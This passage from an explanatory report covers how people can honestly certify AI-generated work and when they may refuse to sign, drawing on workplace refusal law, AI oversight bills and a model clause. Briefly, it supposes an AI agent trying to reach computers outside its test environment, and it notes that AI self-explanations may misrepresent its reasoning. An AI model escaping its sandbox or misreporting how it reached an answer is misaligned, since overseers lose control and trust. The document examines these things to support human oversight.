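The evidence is thin in other ways. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions showed most of the same failings, though newer models may do better. For a signer, the lesson is to look for an expert who knows what a good answer would have required and can say what is missing. In the housing case, that is a surveyor who has traced damp in similar blocks, not just someone with a technical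 degree.

### Hidden inputs and reasoning

Expertise is of limited help when the expert can't see how the system reached its answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer whose AI assistant recommends a design for a program. She can look up the documentation it cites, but not how it weighed speed against readability, or whether it learned to weigh them that way from excellent programmers or bad ones.

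Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the reasons an AI system gives when asked often don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Records made outside the model are more useful. For the damp ranking, the council could require the supplier to hand over the data for each flat, the date of each reading, the software version and any results that staff overrode. It is much easier to write this requirement into the contract before buying the software than to obtain the records after a dispute.

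Liu and colleagues want organisations to write down the reasoning patterns that AI systems use, with the evidence for each pattern, its limits and the name of whoever endorsed it. A surveyor could then criticise a rule such as "treat a ground-floor flat with a north wall as high risk". That would help if the software really follows the rule. If the rule was only written afterwards to explain the ranking, a surveyor who approves it still does not know how the software ranked the flats.

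It is often simpler to test the software's results than to uncover its reasoning. A surveyor can inspect 40 flats without seeing their scores, then check whether the software ranked the damp ones near the top. The official would then know how well the software performed on those 40, though she still couldn't explain how it ranked them.

### What a signer can certify about a checked proof

OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics included both machine-checked proofs and proofs that nobody had formalised. The two kinds look alike to a signer who can't follow advanced mathematics, but she can certify far more about the checked ones.

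Formalising a proof means writing it in a strict language such as Lean, so that a small program can check that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is, and a signer can run the check herself. She can also confirm that the file contains no placeholders, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step with only a warning. Finally, she can have Lean list the axioms that the proof depends on, in case the author has added the conclusion as an axiom.

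After that, she can honestly certify that the formal statement follows from Lean's standard axioms, assuming the checker works, even if she doesn't understand the proof.

She still doesn't know whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, for example, gives 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone could prove in Lean that for all natural numbers a and b, a − b is at least 0. The proof is correct, but a reader who has ordinary subtraction in mind will think Lean has accepted a proof of a false statement. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a valid theorem because there are no even primes greater than 2.

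Research mathematics has subtler versions of both problems, and the definitions may run to many pages. A mathematician has to compare the formal statement, and every non-standard definition in it, with the claim in the paper. This is usually much less work than following the proof. The signer could then write:

> Lean accepted the attached file, which contains no placeholders and uses only the standard axioms. A number theorist, named below, compared the formal statement and its definitions with Theorem 1 and found that they match. I have not followed the proof, and nobody has assessed whether the result is new.

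For an unformalised proof, she would need a mathematician who had read the whole argument. Without one, she should label the result unverified. The label matters more when the release also includes checked proofs, because readers may assume the unchecked ones are credible too.

A checker like Lean couldn't have verified the papers in the Kirgis experiment. The experts objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and no one has a formal rule for either. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid separately from judging whether the theorem is interesting. In most reports the hard part is judging the evidence, so a signer should ask which claims can be checked like a proof and which require that judgment.

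### Relying on instruments and specialists

One might object that signers have always relied on things they couldn't check. A doctor signs a diagnosis based on a blood test without repeating the test, and an engineer trusts a soil laboratory. If that is responsible, it seems unfair to demand more from someone who relies on an AI system.

The objection is right that a signer needn't be able to redo the work. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, say the same of researchers. Their rule for a scientific claim g is

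> P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

P(g) = 1 means that someone presents the claim g as warranted, V(g) = 1 means that people have completed the checks appropriate to it, and R(g) is the set of humans who take responsibility for it. The rule is the same however much of the work an AI did. Completed checks don't guarantee that the claim is true, so the researcher must also judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Stoyanov and Ilieva expect the researcher to understand the essential chain of evidence and be ready to defend it, but not to reproduce every technical step.

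Even this may require more understanding than some cases need, and in others it may not require enough evidence. A tool's track record can substitute for an explanation of how it works. Few doctors could explain how a blood analyser measures potassium, but they are entitled to rely on it because the laboratory regularly tests it on samples of known concentration and stops using it if the readings are off.

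Such reliance is reasonable under certain conditions. Someone must have measured how often the source is right on cases like the present one, and the signer must know the result. The source must not have changed since then or be working outside the range of the tests. There must also be some chance of discovering a wrong answer before it does serious harm, perhaps through a second test or because a patient fails to improve. If the source is a specialist, the signer should also be able to question them, and it helps if the specialist has a licence or a reputation to lose. A licence isn't enough to meet these conditions if the specialist merely passes on an AI's answer, so the signer should ask what the specialist did.

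The council's complaint-sorting system does fairly well by this standard, because the official measured its error rate on a random sample from the batch she was signing for. The damp ranking does badly because, even if its supplier tested it thoroughly, the tests were on other buildings and the council hasn't seen the results. For years the UK Post Office trusted its Horizon accounting system as if it were a calibrated instrument, while branch managers who disputed its figures couldn't get the records that might have proved them right.

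A language model meets these conditions less easily than a thermometer, because its errors are less regular and its supplier may replace it. Even a good record on summarising inspection reports is weak evidence of how well it diagnoses damp.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

A signature from someone who can't check the work may do more harm than no signature. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, made this argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. A rule requiring it still lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the human overseer, when the agency should have had to defend the algorithm on its merits. The rule also shifts accountability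 from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

The experiments with doctors and radiologists support his premise, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently.

An arrangement can also keep a reviewer but take away her choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and anyone could also reject them all. People with one option chose more accurately because the AI had left them the right one, and they rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions. After a crash they could not have prevented, they felt less responsible than the others. An official whose screen offers only an "approve" button is in much the same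 position.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead.

The best reply is that his evidence tells against bad oversight, and abolishing the requirement wouldn't produce the good kind. An agency that no longer needed a human signature might just run the same algorithm with nobody watching. A person with knowledge and control can also catch a failure that no one thought of testing for before adoption, such as a ranking that puts an empty building at the top. Oversight can improve, too. The traffic lights raised doctors' scores, and Faas and colleagues found that people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so even a limited choice may be enough if it is a real one. (The AI in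 that experiment always left the right action among them, except in the last round.)

The reply succeeds only for signers who can find something out and act on it. Where they can't, Green is right, and an organisation shouldn't present the signature to the public as a safeguard. Even where the reply succeeds, his practical demand still holds, and an organisation that wants credit for human oversight should have evidence that its own reviewers catch errors in this kind of output.

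### Choosing what to do

If the official can't reduce the volume or get the expertise, time or records she needs, she may still be able to test the system on cases whose answers are known. For complaints, she could use 300 old ones where the council later learned whether there had been a gas leak or a serious flood. The test cases should resemble the current ones, and the system mustn't have seen the answers. That second condition is harder to meet with forecasts. She could ask a model to predict the repair costs of two years ago from earlier records, but it may have read about that year's building prices in training, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Forecasts that the council filed before the year began are better evidence, but it will take several years to collect enough of them.

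She can also limit her certification to the procedure, which is one of the four things a signer can assert. "We ran the supplier's ranking on 1 March and a surveyor inspected the 40 highest-scoring flats" may be true and still mislead the committee if she chose that procedure because it sounded thorough. For instance, inspecting only the highest-scoring flats can reveal false alarms, but not the damp flats that the software ranked low.

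Labelling an output unverified is honest and takes little effort, and it may be enough for a rough estimate or a list of ideas. The label has to appear beside the claim, because people copy figures into presentations without the introduction. It should also specify what nobody has checked, since "may contain errors" is true of every document.

Labelling an output "unverified" doesn't make it safe to act on. If the council will use the ranking to decide which families to move out before winter, a wrong score could leave a child in a mouldy bedroom, and the label won't help a family who never saw the report. In that case, the council should withhold the ranking and send surveyors to inspect, starting with the flats whose tenants have complained. The case for withholding is stronger the more harm an error would do and the harder it would be to undo. It is weaker if the alternative is worse,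 as it might be if the council had no surveyors and would otherwise guess which flats to choose.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try first | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much output | The backlog would return after any extension | Produce less; check the most important items in full and a random sample of the rest | Certify the sample and its error rate, and label the rest unverified |
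| Too little time | The same signer could finish by a later date | Move the deadline, or issue the checked parts first | Label the unchecked parts, and withhold any that will lead to a decision that is hard to undo |
| Missing expertise | Someone else could judge it from the same papers | Find a specialist who knows what a good answer requires; for a formal proof, run the checker and have a specialist compare the statement with the claim | Certify only the parts that the signer understands, and label or withhold the rest |
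| Hidden inputs or reasoning | Even a specialist would need records that nobody has supplied | Get the records, test the system on known cases, or answer the question by another route | Certify only the procedure if an error would do little harm; otherwise withhold the output |
| No known right answer yet | No person or record could settle it before the signing date | Compare the system's earlier predictions with what happened | Present it as an opinion, with its assumptions, a range and a date for comparing it with the outcome; withhold it if the decision needs more certainty than that |

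## Deciding who may refuse and on what grounds

Suppose the director of housing asks the council official to certify that the damp ranking correctly identifies the flats most at risk, and the official refuses. She doesn't need anyone's permission to refuse, since only she can give her signature. But she needs to know what the council may do to her afterwards, and her colleagues need to know whether they can still use the ranking.

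Whoever drafts a right to refuse must decide who holds it and what it stops, which could be one signature, one person's task or everybody's work. They must also set the grounds for refusing, including what the person must believe and how serious the feared harm must be. Finally, they must decide what notice the person owes and what other work continues in the meantime.

These choices depend on each other. A council can let every employee refuse to sign on fairly slight grounds, because a missing signature rarely does much damage. It would want stronger grounds before letting any employee shut down the repairs service. Over decades, safety law and nursing have developed very different rules about who may refuse what, and on what grounds.

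### Dangerous work in US factories

On 28 June 1974 a maintenance worker at Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, fell to his death through a wire-mesh screen. The screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that dropped from overhead conveyors. Whirlpool had begun installing stronger mesh but hadn't reached the place where he fell, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). After his death the company forbade its maintenance staff to step on the screen or its frame.

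Two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was dangerous and complained to the maintenance superintendent. On 9 July they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the number, and Deemer called that day. The next night their foreman ordered them onto a section of the old mesh, apparently violating the company's own ban. They refused, and Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

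The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which forbids employers to punish workers for using their rights under the Act. The Act doesn't mention a right to refuse work, but the Secretary had inferred one in a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld.

The regulation is still in force, and it is much narrower than the story might suggest. Under its text, which FindLaw reproduces, workers generally have no right to "walk off the job" because conditions may be unsafe. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* sets out five conditions for an exception. The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, must refuse in good faith, and must have no reasonable and safe alternative. There must be too little time to get an inspection, unless one has already taken place. Where possible, the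 worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger and failed to get it corrected.

Even a worker who meets all five conditions has only a limited right to refuse. Deemer and Cornwell could stay off the screen, but the regulation did not let them make Whirlpool repair it or order anyone else off it. Refusing is also a risk, because the employer may punish the worker if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court said the reprimands were clearly discriminatory, but left a lower court to decide whether the men should get their six hours' pay.

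Labor Department staff have found the test hard to apply. In the memo *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, the head of the department's whistleblower directorate gives the example of a labourer who refused when his employer told him to drive a forklift, saying he had never had the training (Garrahan, 2016). The employer fired him about ten minutes later. Investigators dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called OSHA, without asking whether he'd had time to. Possible misuse of the refusal test came up in about 22% of the cases that the department's internal reviewers discussed in the 2014 fiscal year.

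Investigators also tended to stop once they had decided that a refusal didn't qualify for protection. Garrahan reminded them that workers usually complain about a hazard before they refuse the work, and that the law protects the complaint separately. A laborer who twice reported that poor protective equipment had caused infections in his hands was still protected for those reports, though his refusal to work probably failed the test. A rule for signers should also protect complaints separately, so that an official who is unsure whether her grounds justify a refusal can still say what worries her.

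### Stopping work offshore

US rules for offshore oil and gas give workers much more power. 30 CFR 250.1930, unchanged since 2013, requires every operator to give "all personnel" the authority to stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when they face an imminent risk or danger.

The rule defines the danger as anything in the workplace that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who is ordered to stop must do so at once, and the person in charge of the work must ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. The operator must name in advance the person with "ultimate work authority" on the platform. Work resumes when that person decides that there is no danger or that it has passed, and the decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

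A cook on a platform who sees a crane swinging a load over welders can therefore halt the lift without first asking the crane operator to fix the problem. The cook is in no danger and may know nothing about cranes. Under the factory rule, the cook would have no claim, because that rule covers only people protecting themselves from danger.

The offshore rule that anyone on board may stop work makes sense because anyone might be the first to notice a danger. Delaying a lift by ten minutes usually does little harm, but a blowout can kill the whole crew. Operators have to explain the procedure to new arrivals and review it in safety meetings, so workers know they have the authority before they need it.

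### Safe harbor for Texas nurses

Texas's "safe harbor" procedure lets a nurse who objects to an assignment ask a committee of fellow nurses to decide whether it would breach the nurse's duty to a patient. The nurse does not have to show that anyone's life is in immediate danger. The procedure covers licensed vocational, registered and advanced practice nurses at employers with eight or more nurses, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*.

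The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) defines that duty as whatever the nursing board's professional standards require. The duty includes administrative decisions that directly affect a nurse's ability to meet those standards, so a nurse can object to a ward's staffing as well as to a treatment. A nurse acts in good faith if there is "a reasonable factual or legal basis" for the request, even if the nurse turns out to be wrong about the assignment.

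A nurse must invoke safe harbor before doing the work, but can do so mid-shift if the assignment changes. A nurse who accepted five patients at seven o'clock and hears at midnight that three more are coming can invoke it before taking them. The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) explains that the notice must be in writing. If a patient needs the nurse immediately, the nurse can tell the supervisor, who must write the request down, and then complete a full account before going home.

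Nurses who invoke safe harbor can also carry on with the assignment under protest while the committee considers it, and the nursing board can't discipline them for doing so. This suits a hospital ward, where patients are better off with an overstretched nurse than with none. A nurse who refuses outright has weaker protection. The employer must take the committee's finding into account before punishing the refusal, but the finding doesn't bind a nurse administrator who believes in good faith that the committee was wrong about the nurse's duty.

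Working under protest doesn't suit signatures well. A nurse who accepts three patients too many can still look after all eight as well as possible, but an official who signs a statement she has no basis for has already done the wrong thing, whatever she writes in a covering note. Texas makes a similar exception for nurses, who can't use safe harbor to go ahead with fraud or falsification, or with work they lack the basic skill to do. The official could still prepare, format and keep checking the report under protest, as long as she doesn't sign it.

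### Why danger tests fit a doubtful report badly

| | US dangerous work (29 CFR 1977.12) | US offshore (30 CFR 250.1930) | Texas safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Employees | All personnel | Nurses whose employer must have a peer review committee |
| What it stops | The worker's own task | The dangerous activity, for everyone | Nothing automatically; the nurse may refuse or work under protest |
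| What the person must believe | That the danger is real, in good faith and on grounds a reasonable person would share | That there is an imminent risk | That the work would breach a duty, with a reasonable factual or legal basis |
| How serious the harm must be | Death or serious injury to the worker | Death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | Breach of the duty to a patient, or of nursing law or rules |
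| Notice | Ask the employer to correct the danger first, where possible | None needed beforehand | In writing before starting, or orally if a patient can't wait |
| Other work | The worker takes a safe alternative if there is one | Only the dangerous work stops | The nurse may even continue the disputed work |

The official would meet almost none of the factory rule's conditions. The damp ranking can't injure her. It might injure a child in a flat that the software ranked too low, but that would happen over a winter. She would have plenty of time to call an inspector, though there may not be one who deals with rankings. An error in the contractor's bonus wouldn't physically hurt anyone.

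A drafter could fix some of this by lowering the threshold, for example to "serious harm to anyone, including financial harm". But a danger test would still require the wrong kind of evidence. Deemer and Cornwell could point to a screen that a colleague had fallen through twelve days earlier. The official has no evidence that the ranking is wrong. She objects because the supplier won't show her any evidence that it is right. If she has to show a reasonable fear of harm, her case gets weaker the less the supplier tells her.

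A better test is whether the signer has an adequate basis for the statement she is signing. She is well placed to know whether she does, and under this test the supplier's secrecy supports her case for refusing.

Railway workers are in a position closer to hers. According to OSHA, two federal laws protect rail and transit staff who refuse to authorise the use of hazardous equipment, track or structures. An inspector who refuses to clear a bridge is withholding an approval that others want to rely on, much like someone who refuses to sign a report. But these laws require the worker to reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Seven other federal laws each forbid employers to punish a worker for refusing a task that the worker reasonably believes would violate that law. These laws don't require physical danger, but they help a signer only if her report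 falls under one of them.

Other parts of the factory rule are worth keeping. Good faith and asking for a correction first matter just as much in an office. The "no reasonable alternative" condition can apply there too, since a signer who can't certify the whole statement can often certify part of it.

### California's bill on overriding AI

In 2026 California came close to protecting health workers who disagree with AI. Assemblymember Liz Ortega's bill, AB 2575, dealt with clinical decision support systems, which give clinicians predictions or recommendations about diagnosis and treatment. Ortega argued that employers were pressing staff to defer to these systems and that staff risked the blame when the advice was bad. The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions co-sponsored the bill.

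According to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the bill's 23 April version, hospitals and clinics would have had to tell staff that they could override an AI system's output if their judgment, the standard of care or the law required it. Employers could not have punished a worker "based solely on" overriding the output or relying on it. Anyone who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. The bill would also have limited one legal defence for the companies and hospitals behind the system.

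The analysis gives a good example of an output that somebody ought to override. A hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to predict which new patients were in most danger. One of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. Asthmatics in the records had been less likely to die, but only because doctors knew the danger they were in and automatically gave them more care. A nurse who followed that recommendation and sent an asthmatic home might have killed the patient.

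Protection from retaliation wouldn't have made nurses notice such mistakes. Doctors and radiologists often followed wrong AI advice in experiments where no employer was pressuring them, so fear can't explain those results. The analysis describes one such experiment from 2023, in which a biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. Still, a nurse who expects a reprimand for each override has one more reason to follow the AI's advice.

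Hospitals, health insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill. They called it overly broad and impossible to implement, and warned that it could cover medication alerts that had worked well for years. The University of California expected to spend about $30 million a year on compliance, mainly on auditing suppliers' systems for the information the bill would have made hospitals disclose. Enforcing the retaliation ban would have cost the Labor Commissioner far less, a little over $300,000 a year.

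CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) summarizes the final version of the bill, dated 4 September, and the summary no longer includes the disclosure duties. This version opens with a declaration that workers who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment, and it keeps the retaliation ban and the complaint route. The bill had reached the floor of both houses on 31 August. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that members of the nurses' association were picketing Kaiser hospitals that week over the use of AI.

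Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. He praised its aims and urged the legislature to try again, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. His reasons for the veto were that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The standard would have caused trouble for both sides. Suppose a hospital fires a nurse a week after she overrode a recommendation, and says she had also been late twice. She would probably lose because the override was not the sole reason, even if nobody had minded the lateness before. But suppose another nurse overrides a correct warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for no good reason, and the patient dies. If the hospital tried to discipline her for a terrible clinical decision, she could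 argue that it was punishing her solely for overriding, because the decision and the override are the same act.

To reject that argument, the Labor Commissioner would have to decide whether the override was competent nursing, so the governor's first objection leads to his second.

A new bill could deal with both. It could make the test whether the override contributed to the punishment, as several US whistleblower laws do, and give the employer a defense if it shows that it would have done the same anyway. The Labor Commissioner can judge the employer's motives, as employment regulators routinely do, and a panel of clinicians could decide whether the override met the standard of care. Texas already sends nursing questions to nurses, and questions about whether a doctor's order was medically reasonable to the medical staff or medical director.

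### What California enacted instead

On the day he vetoed AB 2575, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to preserve licensed providers' ability to exercise independent professional judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI alone to perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. Mia Bonta, the bill's author, said in a statement published by National Nurses United that technology "should not replace human decision-making in health care".

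Mostly the same people argued over this bill. The nurses' association sponsored it, and hospital groups, health plans and technology companies told KALW that the bill's definition of AI was too broad.

AB 1979 imposes a duty on hospitals, whereas AB 2575 would have given workers a claim. A hospital that reprimanded every nurse who overrode its software would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment. But as Sheppard describes it, the Act is enforced by the medical boards and other licensing boards, which can discipline licence holders and seek injunctions but can't give a nurse her job back. In the two law firms' descriptions, the Act doesn't give a worker who has suffered retaliation a right to file a complaint.

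A third law from the same day, SB 947, will help a little from 1 July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on the output of software that scores or assesses staff, according to Holland & Knight. A human must corroborate the decision with other evidence. So if a hospital's software marks a nurse down for frequent overrides, her manager will have to look at her work before acting, but could still discipline her for the overrides afterwards.

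### The EU's right to disregard an output

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act appears to go further. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

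Like the deployers' duties in Article 26(2), these requirements will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

A working stop button satisfies the last of these requirements whether or not anyone dares to press it. Article 14(4) concerns what the system lets a person do, and it applies mainly to the company that builds the system, which usually doesn't employ the overseer. The recruiter with a target of 300 candidates a day might stop a CV-sorting system because it seems to be rejecting everyone over fifty. The system halts as designed, but she misses her target and her manager gives her a poor appraisal. The provider has still done everything that Article 14(4) requires.

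She might have an argument under Article 26(2), which requires her employer to give overseers the necessary authority. If her employer punishes her for using that authority, she arguably doesn't have it. But a breach leads to a fine for the employer, and the Act gives her no way to get a better appraisal. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, so the directive may protect her if she reports the system to a regulator, but pressing the button isn't a report. She would have to rely on national employment law or her contract for protection against dismissal.

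### Writers and AI laboratories

Film and television writers in the United States got such a right through their union contract. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, which ran until 1 May 2026, a company could not require a writer to write with AI software, and a writer who wanted to use it needed the company's consent. The company also had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI.

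A writer who declined to use AI didn't have to fear harm, give notice or have a good reason. The studios could agree to this because a refusal stopped so little, as the writer still had to deliver the script. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* states that OSHA can't enforce contracts that give workers a right to refuse, so the writers' right also depended on their union. The right concerned how writers did their own work. A similar clause would let the council official calculate the repair times herself, but it wouldn't help her when the director asks her to vouch for somebody else's AI ranking.

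AI laboratories have the opposite problem, because a refusal there could stop a great deal. In June 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies to let employees raise concerns about risks without retaliation. Giving employees the authority to stop work would go much further.

A laboratory that wanted to give its staff this authority could start from the offshore rule, and parts of it would work well. A researcher who sees an AI agent trying to reach computers outside its test environment is in much the same position as the cook watching the crane. The danger is immediate, anyone might be the first to see it, and a pause of an hour does little harm. The requirement for an orderly stop also matters, because stopping an agent halfway through changing a database may leave the database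 in a worse state than before.

The word "imminent" causes more difficulty. A researcher may be convinced that a model now in training will, once on sale, help someone make a biological weapon. That would be far worse than most accidents on a drilling platform, but it is months away and depends on decisions others haven't made yet. If "imminent" includes this kind of danger, any employee pessimistic about AI could halt any training run indefinitely, but if it doesn't, the authority won't cover what worries staff most.

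One solution is to treat the two cases differently. Everyone could have the power to halt a system that is doing something dangerous now. For dangers that arise only on release, the company could require the people who tested the model to sign certifications, and protect any who refuse. The researcher who worries about weapons should then be able to send those people the concern in writing before they sign.

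### Obstruction, delay and wrong overrides

Employers have long worried that workers would use a right to refuse against them. Whirlpool argued that Congress had withheld such a right in 1970 to stop workers from intimidating or harassing employers by walking out. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It concluded that Congress had mainly been concerned about a clause in one bill that would have let workers stay away from toxic substances without losing pay, which opponents called "strike with pay".

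An official who dislikes the repairs contractor could misuse the right to refuse by raising a new doubt every Friday to hold up its bonus. The best protection is to make her write down each doubt and what would settle it, because invented doubts are tedious to keep up in writing, and to have her carry on with her other work so that refusing doesn't get her time off.

There is little evidence on how often people abuse these rights. According to Garrahan, the Labor Department closed 165 complaints over unprotected refusals in the 2014 fiscal year and 138 in 2015, out of more than 4,000 workplace safety retaliation complaints it closed each year without a full investigation. Those numbers are small for a country the size of the United States, but they leave out everyone who refused and never complained. Some of the 303 workers may well have had good grounds, since investigators often misapplied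 the test.

Delay also does harm. A month's argument over the damp ranking could hold up families the council wants to move before winter. A drafter can reduce this harm by limiting the refusal to certification. If the official declines to certify the ranking, the director can still use it and tell the committee that nobody has vouched for it. Stop-work authority removes that option, which is a good reason to require stronger grounds for it.

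The hardest objection concerns people who override a correct output. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 patients into urgent and non-urgent and gets 950 right. Nurses override 30 of its 50 mistakes and correct them, but they also override 40 of the 950 correct answers. These nurses are good at spotting errors, since they reject 60% of the wrong answers and only about 4% of the right ones. Even so, 940 patients now end up in the correct group instead of 950. More generally, if a fraction e of the outputs is wrong, and people override a fraction h of the wrong ones and f of the right ones, overriding improves accuracy only if

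> e × h > (1 − e) × f

where every override of a wrong output is assumed to put it right. With e at 5%, the nurses would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. As systems get more accurate, e shrinks and this gets harder.

Error counts can mislead, however, because some errors are more serious than others. If the system's 30 mistakes would have sent seriously ill people home, and the nurses' 40 mistakes kept healthy people in for an extra hour, the overrides did more good than harm. A hospital can check this by recording overrides and what happened to the patients. It might then require a second opinion before anyone overrides a certain kind of warning. It can do all this without punishing nurses who override in good faith, and it will get more honest records if it doesn't punish them.

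This objection is much weaker against a refusal to sign. A nurse who overrides a system replaces its answer with her own, which may be worse, whereas the official who won't certify the ranking doesn't replace it with another. If the ranking was right, the council has lost some time and gone without a signature it shouldn't have had yet. An organisation can therefore protect refusals to sign more generously than overrides.

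### A model clause

The council could adopt a clause like this one:

> 1. Anyone the council asks to certify a piece of work may refuse if they reasonably believe they lack an adequate basis for any statement in the certification. They do not have to show that the work is wrong.
> 2. They must first make any checks for which they have the time, skill and access.
> 3. They must tell the person who asked, in writing and as soon as they can, which statements they will not certify, why, and what would settle the doubt. If they could honestly certify something narrower, they must offer to do so.
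> 4. A refusal stops only the certification. Nobody may use the person's name in support of the work. Anyone the council asks to sign instead must first see the written refusal.
> 5. The person carries on with their other work, and with any checks that might settle the doubt.
> 6. The council may not dismiss, discipline or disadvantage anyone because they raised a doubt in good faith or refused under this clause, even if the work turns out to be right. If the doubt or refusal contributed to such a decision, the council must show that it would have made the same decision without it.

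Paragraph 4 covers a manager who responds to a refusal by finding someone more willing to sign. The manager may do this, since the second person might know something the first didn't, but the second person must be shown the objection before signing. Paragraph 6 avoids the "solely based on" problem and protects expressing doubt separately from refusing to sign.

The clause protects staff better in an employment contract or union agreement than in a staff handbook that the council can rewrite next month. Texas gives its nurses stronger protection, because no contract can remove their safe harbor rights.

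In the first case, the damp ranking, the official asks the supplier on Monday how it tested the software, and the supplier declines to tell her. On Tuesday she writes to the director that she won't certify that the ranking correctly identifies the flats most at risk, because nobody at the council knows how well the software performs on buildings like theirs. She suggests having a surveyor test it on 40 flats. In the meantime, she offers to certify that the council ran the software on 1 March and hasn't tested the results, and she goes back to the complaints.

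Her refusal is valid because she made the only check she could, named the statement and said what would help. It will remain valid even if the surveyor reports in April that the ranking was excellent, because on Tuesday she had no way to know that.

Suppose she also refuses to certify that the payments in section 2 match the council's ledger. She writes that an AI system compiled the section and that AI systems make mistakes. That is true, but she refuses to open the ledger, even though she has it, she has compared payments with it before, and the director has given her the week to do it again.

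This refusal fails at paragraph 2. The director may tell her to compare the payments and, if she still won't, may treat that like a refusal to do any other part of her job. The director must not hold her remark about AI systems against her, as long as she meant it. If she compares the payments and finds one that doesn't match, she can refuse to sign until someone corrects it. If they all match and she still feels uneasy about AI, she should sign, because she is confirming only that the payments match the ledger, which she now knows.

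## Handling a refusal

On Tuesday the council official told the director of housing in writing that she wouldn't certify the damp ranking. Under the model clause, her refusal stops only the certification. The director still has a ranking that nobody has vouched for, and a committee is expecting it.

### From refusal to decision

The director should first hold the ranking, so that nobody sends it out or acts on it while the objection is open. Otherwise, a housing officer might promise a family that it will move before Christmas, and rejecting the ranking could then mean breaking that promise. The hold needs an end date, because refusing to sign does not give someone the power to stop work.

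The director should then write a short summary of the official's reason and ask her whether the summary is accurate. Objections tend to lose detail as people pass them up the hierarchy. For example, "Nobody has tested this on buildings like ours" becomes "she doesn't trust AI", which is much easier to dismiss.

The council should save the evidence the same day, including the ranking, the data behind it, the software version and any instructions that staff gave. The supplier may update the software overnight, and a language model may produce a different answer to the same request the next day, so a council that waits a month may no longer be able to establish what was in dispute.

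The next step is to get a second opinion from a competent person with no stake in the deadline, in this case a surveyor. Without that opinion, the director has to choose between an official who may be overcautious and a manager who wants the report out, and will probably side with whoever is more senior. A second AI system can't replace the surveyor because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

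The director should also say at the start when they will decide. Otherwise, the official can end up with a veto because the argument never ends, or the ranking can go out on the committee date because nobody said it couldn't. It helps to agree that if nobody has decided by the deadline, the report goes out without the disputed statement.

Finally, the director should record the decision, the reasons for it and their own name. If an error comes to light a year later and there is no record, others may also remember having had doubts, and the official will have no proof of who overruled her.

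Sometimes the second opinion doesn't settle the matter in time; the surveyor may need three weeks, for example, when the families can't wait that long. Someone then has to decide whether to go ahead over the official's objection. UK central government has a long-established procedure for making this decision.

### Written directions in UK government

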